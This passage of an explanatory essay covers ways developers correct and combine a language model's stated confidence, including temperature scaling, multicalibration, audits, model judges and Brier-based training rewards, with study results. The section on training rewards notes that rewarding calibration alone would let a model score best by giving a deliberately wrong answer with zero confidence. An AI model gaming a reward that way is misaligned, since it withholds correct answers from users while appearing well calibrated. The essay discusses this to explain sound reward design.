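To test a language model, a researcher could draw questions at random from a defined subject and tell the model how they were drawn. The researcher should also sort the questions into hard and easy by a feature available to the model, like the margin of years in the life-expectancy test, because sorting by the model's own score would bring back the effect of luck. If the gap were still larger than the simulation predicts, that would be good evidence that the model's confidence exceeds what its information supports.

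Someone can use a model's calibration record to correct it without deciding whether the model was irrational, and Dorst himself recommends calibration scores for improving later judgements. But the cause of the gap affects whether the correction will work next time. If the coin reader looked only at her tests with 60% accuracy and lowered her confidence by the 12.7-point gap, she would be 12.7 points underconfident on an average new test. A model's developers would make the same mistake if they measured its calibration only on questions they had chosen because it did badly on them. They could score a new random sample to see how much of the gap remains.

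## How can a trained model combine its estimates in practice?

Once people have scored a random sample of a model's answers, its developers can use the sample to correct the model's stated credences, to combine several self-estimates, or to train the model to give better estimates. Correcting the stated credences takes the least work, because it changes only the number the user sees.

### Correcting a single estimate

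Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every stated credence by one number, T. The developers choose the T that gives the best score on held-out answers, which were not used to train the model. The curve that halves log-odds is temperature scaling with a T of 2.

A single number takes little data to estimate, but it can only pull all credences towards 0.5 or push them all away from it. It can't repair our model's four-point curve, on which answers marked 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.97 are right 68%, 72%, 75% and 88% of the time. The 0.60 has to rise and the 0.90 has to fall. Adding a constant helps:

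corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds.

If the four marks are equally common, the best fit is a = 0.54 and b = 0.36, which gives corrected credences of 0.66, 0.72, 0.79 and 0.86. The treaty answer's 0.79 is still 4 points too high, because the real curve isn't straight on this scale.

Histogram binning corrects a model's stated credences without assuming a formula for the calibration curve. It sorts answers into bins by stated credence and replaces each credence with the share of right answers in its bin. This can follow a curve of any shape, but every bin needs its own data. If the true accuracy in a bin is 75%, chance typically moves the estimate by about 9 percentage points with 25 answers and about 2 with 400.

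Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, started with a confidence score for each answer that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave on four sets of questions. Histogram binning lowered the Brier score on held-out answers by 29% to 61%.

### Fitting weights to several estimates

Suppose the developers have 3,000 scored answers. For each answer, the model stated its credence that it was right, then made a second estimate after rereading its working. The developers can split the questions at random into three sets of 1,000, keeping reworded versions of the same question in the same set.

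1. On the first set, they fit a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds that an answer is right as w₀ + w₁L₁ + w₂L₂. Here L₁ and L₂ are the log-odds of the two self-estimates, and the fitted weights are those that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.
2. On the second set, they compare the regression's output with the share of answers that were right, and fit a curve to correct it. Weights that fit the first set too closely usually make the output too extreme on new answers, and a T slightly above 1 can repair this.
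3. On the third set, they score the final credences against simpler methods, such as the stated credence with its own curve. If the second self-estimate doesn't improve the score, they can drop it.

Fitting the weights jointly matters because the two estimates share errors. Suppose both estimates are 0.90, each should be corrected to 0.75 on its own, their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and the prior is 0.5. A regression on either estimate alone would give it a weight of 0.5. Adding the two estimates' log-odds with those weights would return the original log-odds, a credence of 0.90. A regression on both estimates gives each a weight of only 0.28, because each adds little once the other has been used. The resulting credence is 0.772, the same as from the correlation formula, but nobody has to estimate the correlation.

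The constant w₀ corrects for a shared prior in the same way. For two calibrated reports with independent errors and a prior of 0.76, the fitted constant would be −1.15, which subtracts the prior's log-odds once.

Fixed weights have no such protection. Meyer and colleagues averaged each model's stated confidence in a trivia answer with the agreement of three further samples. DeepSeek Flash's Brier score improved from 0.042 to 0.040, while Claude Sonnet 5's worsened from 0.049 to 0.069, and chance could explain either change. Fitted weights could differ between the two models, but each gave only eight or nine wrong answers, which is too few to fit them.

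### Why the test answers must be new

A method that fits the noise in a sample will look better on that sample than it is. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time regardless of the confidence it states, and its developers sort 100 answers into 20 bins of five. Some bins will contain five right answers and others only two or three. If the developers set each answer's credence to the share of right answers in its bin, the calibration error on these 100 answers is zero and the expected Brier score is 0.15. That is better than the 0.1875 expected from giving every answer 0.75, but on new answers the bins' expected score would be 0.225, which is worse.

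The third set guards against a subtler version of this mistake. If developers try 20 combinations and keep the one that does best on the second set, its score on that set is partly due to luck, so they need to test it on answers that had no influence on the choice.

With only 100 scored answers, a three-way split leaves too few in each set. Temperature scaling alone is then a better choice than a regression. The developers can also test a method by repeatedly fitting it to 90 answers and scoring it on the other ten.

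### Calibration within groups

A calibration curve can be correct on average and wrong about every subject, because errors on different subjects can cancel. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is underconfident about US state capitals and overconfident about citations to mathematical theorems.

Multicalibration requires calibration within each of many groups, which may overlap. If the treaty answer belongs to both "history" and "dates", then 75% of the history answers and 75% of the date answers given a credence of 0.75 must be right. The usual procedure for achieving multicalibration starts from an ordinary set of credences.

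1. Round the credences to a grid, such as multiples of 0.05.
2. For every group and every credence on the grid, find the gap between that credence and the share of right answers. Square the gap and multiply it by the proportion of all answers that fall there.
3. Where this product is largest, replace the credence with the observed share.
4. Repeat until every remaining product is small.

Suppose 10% of all answers are dates given a credence of 0.75, and only 64% of those dates are right. Changing their credence to 0.64 lowers the Brier score by 0.10 × 0.11², or about 0.0012. The change may worsen the calibration of history answers, so the procedure has to repeat. Apart from small rounding effects, each step lowers the score.

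A less demanding alternative is to add a term for each group to the logistic regression. Detommaso and colleagues show that this makes the average credence in each group match the model's accuracy on that group in the fitting data. Within a group, though, high credences can still be too high and low ones too low.

Grouping answers by the reasoning behind them, as well as by subject, can also be useful. Fedorova and colleagues had a language model answer set questions about the reasoning Qwen3-8B wrote before each answer, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step. After correction by topic, computer security answers with credences between 0.70 and 0.80 looked well calibrated, with an average credence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But only 50.0% were right when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the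 other 53 answers.

The table gives their Brier scores on held-out answers. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and the last two sets consist of questions with short factual answers.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One curve for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
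| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both kinds of group | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Most of the improvement comes from the single curve. Grouping by reasoning then helps more than grouping by topic on three of the four sets, so a model's written reasoning can add information that neither its confidence score nor the subject contains. Fedorova and colleagues point out that the reasoning only has to correlate with the errors, even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the model reached its answer.

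Adding groups may not help, and it takes data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that in the worst case, if the number of groups can grow as the permitted error ε shrinks, multicalibration needs roughly 1/ε³ scored examples, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 5 percentage points would take 8,000 examples instead of 400, and an error of 2.5 points would take 64,000 instead of 1,600. Ordinary calibration needs so few examples because a model can achieve it by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy.

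The difference in exponent disappears if the number of groups is fixed. Ten overlapping groups divide the answers into at most 1,024 combinations, and one can estimate the accuracy of each combination separately. But a factor of 1,024 is still large. Small groups also increase the data required, which Roth and Tolbert note is inversely proportional to the frequency of the rarest group. Doubling the number of groups adds much less to the data required than adding one group that contains one answer in a thousand.

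### Auditing by confidence level

When scored answers are scarce, developers can use the model's confidence just to sort its answers, and take the accuracy of each group from a random sample. Suppose a model has given 10,000 answers on a new subject. It marked 8,000 of them as high confidence, 1,500 as medium and 500 as low. Checking 160, 30 and 10 of these finds that 75%, 60% and 40% are right. The estimated accuracy is then

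0.80 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.71.

This estimate is sound even if the model gave its high-confidence answers a 99% chance of being right, because the sum doesn't use that figure. The rates for the three groups also form a rough calibration curve for the new subject.

Checking mostly low-confidence answers, where the errors are, suits someone who wants to fix errors, but it is a poor way to measure accuracy. In this example, checking equal numbers from each group would raise the typical error of the estimate from 3.1 to 4.3 points, because the high-confidence group makes up 80% of the total but would get only a third of the checks. Choi and colleagues found that checking equal numbers would have raised their typical error for GPT-5.5 from 2.46 to 4.56 points.

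A second language model could do some of the checking. If it accepts a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, and accepts a share q overall, then the accuracy is

(q − f)/(s − f).

The formula can correct even the estimate of the model that passed 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. That model put its accuracy at 92.5%, and the formula gives (0.925 − 0.85)/(0.95 − 0.85), or 75%. But someone has to score answers to measure those two rates, and dividing by 0.10 multiplies any error in the numerator by ten.

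Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers and calculated how many human labels each judge would save under ideal conditions. Only 6 of the 56 pairings would have saved any labels on MMLU-Pro, and none would have on MMMU-Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it as the judge would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. About 80.5% of GPT-5.5's answers were right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

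### Training the self-estimate

Developers can also train a model to give better estimates. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model gets no extra reward for distinguishing a guess from an answer it is sure of.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtract the Brier score from the reward. With c as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

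c − (q − c)².

Because the Brier score is proper, the model should state p for an answer that has probability p of being right. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 75% chance of being right earns 0.5625 on average, and one with a 20% chance earns 0.04.

If only calibration were rewarded, the 75% answer would score −0.1875 and the 20% answer −0.16, so the worse answer would score higher. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with a confidence of 0, would get the highest possible score, 0.

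The choice of scoring rule also matters. The logarithmic score is proper, but its penalty for a confident error is unbounded. If it replaced the Brier score in the combined reward, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, and the deliberate error would again do better. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded rule.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so many answers were uncertain. They then tested the model on six other sets of questions. For comparison, they trained a second copy of the original model as a classifier, only to estimate whether the first model's answers were right. Calibration errors are in percentage points.

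| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| The same, with the better classifier | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

Accuracy was barely lower on HotpotQA and slightly higher elsewhere. Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34 points.

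The results were less clear in mathematics. The calibration reward and the classifiers both had an error of 10 points, but the classifiers were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. When training with the calibration reward started from 500 worked examples that included another model's analyses of uncertainty, its AUROC rose to 0.78 and its error fell to 8 points. However, accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model rewarded only for correctness.

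Training the answer and the confidence separately avoids that risk, since a classifier can't change the answers it judges. But it requires training and running two models. Meyer and colleagues mention another approach, a 2026 method called ORCE, which optimises a model's answers and its stated confidence separately.

The target can also be a success rate instead of the correctness of a single answer. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking a model for its chance of success before it answers, then having it answer the same question many times and scoring the forecast against the share of right answers with a proper scoring rule. If the model forecasts 0.90 and gets 15 out of 20 right, the squared error is 0.0225. The paper gives a formula but no measured gains. The forecast applies to the question, not to a particular answer. A model that answers 1648 fifteen times and 1658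 five times may be right to forecast 0.75, but it shouldn't give 0.75 to whichever date it produces.

After any such training, the developers have to fit a new calibration curve, as they would after a change of instructions.

### When the questions change

The main objection to all of these methods is that a correction learned on one kind of question may fail on another. Our model's 75% accuracy at 0.90 confidence could come from answers split equally between well-documented events, where it is right 95% of the time, and obscure ones, where it is right 55% of the time. If the users then change and 80% of these answers concern obscure events, only 63% will be right, even though the model is as accurate on each kind of question as before.

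Multicalibration would have prevented this failure, because a model with separate figures of 0.95 and 0.55 can keep using them when the mixture changes. But multicalibration can't prevent failures in which accuracy changes within a group, for instance because the new questions about obscure events are harder than the old ones. Detecting that kind of change requires new scores. An audit of 100 answers would usually be enough to show that 0.75 had become 0.63, since accuracy in a sample of that size typically varies by about 5 points by chance.

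Until those scores are available, the model's self-assessment should get more weight than it did on familiar questions. In the formula that treats the self-assessment as k scored answers, n should count only scored answers to questions like the new ones. A thousand answers about history may add almost nothing to n for chemistry. But k may also be smaller, since a model's self-assessment can be less accurate on an unfamiliar subject.

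Developers can test whether the calibration curve or the model's self-assessment better predicts its accuracy on a new subject by leaving out one subject at a time. They fit the curve on the remaining subjects, use it to predict the model's accuracy on the missing one, and compare its error with the self-assessment's. If the self-assessments are usually closer, that is evidence for relying on them when the subject is new.

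The published evidence that self-assessment transfers better is encouraging but limited. Damani and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence alongside its answers, and on new subjects its stated confidence was slightly more accurate than that of separately trained classifiers. After training on HotpotQA, the model's error on other subjects was 21 points, against 24 and 33 for the two classifiers. After training on mathematics, it was 25 points, against 27 and 33. They suggest that a model that judges its own answers can use the same internal information for both tasks. However, they tested only one small model and didn't compare its stated confidence with a simple fitted curve, and an error of 21 points is too large for most uses.

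Fedorova and colleagues' results suggest why corrections based on a model's own output might transfer to new questions. They looked at answers with initial scores above 0.90 in six subjects. In all six, a single curve for all answers gave too much credence when the written reasoning expressed uncertainty and too little when it didn't. Corrections based only on the reasoning also improved calibration within topics, although the procedure never used the topics. Each correction worked best on the question set it came from, but those that used reasoning still worked well on other sets. This is evidence for using signs of doubt in a model's reasoning, which is not quite the same as trusting the reliability figure it gives when asked.

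### Answering or abstaining

The combined credence finally has to settle whether the model answers at all. Suppose a right answer gains G, a wrong one loses L, and abstaining is worth A. The model should answer when its credence is above

(L + A)/(G + L).

Suppose a correct answer gains 1, a wrong answer loses 4, and abstaining scores 0. The threshold for answering is then 0.80, so the model should withhold a treaty date in which it has credence 0.75. If abstaining sends the question to a historian, which is worth 0.4 after paying her, the threshold rises to 0.88. If having no answer leaves the user worse off by 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.70 and the model should give the date. The stakes change the threshold but not the credence. If the model lowers its credence because errors are harmful, the loss from an error is counted twice when someone then applies the threshold.

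Small errors near the threshold do little harm. In the first case, answering loses 0.05 on average at a credence of 0.79 and gains 0.05 at 0.81. Larger errors matter more, and Meyer and colleagues found that rewording the request can cause them. The developers should therefore use the same wording in practice as when they fitted the curve.

As Jessica Hullman explains in *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, a calibrated credence does not show how much is known about the credence itself. That omission makes no difference to a single decision of this kind, but it matters when the same decision will be made many times.

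Suppose the model will face 1,000 similar questions, and its developers think its accuracy on them is equally likely to be 75% or 89%. The average is 82%, so the model should answer, for an expected total gain of 100. If people instead score the first 100 answers before anyone relies on them, the developers will usually learn which figure is right. They can then have the model answer the other 900 questions only if its accuracy is 89%, for an expected gain of nearly 200 before the cost of scoring.
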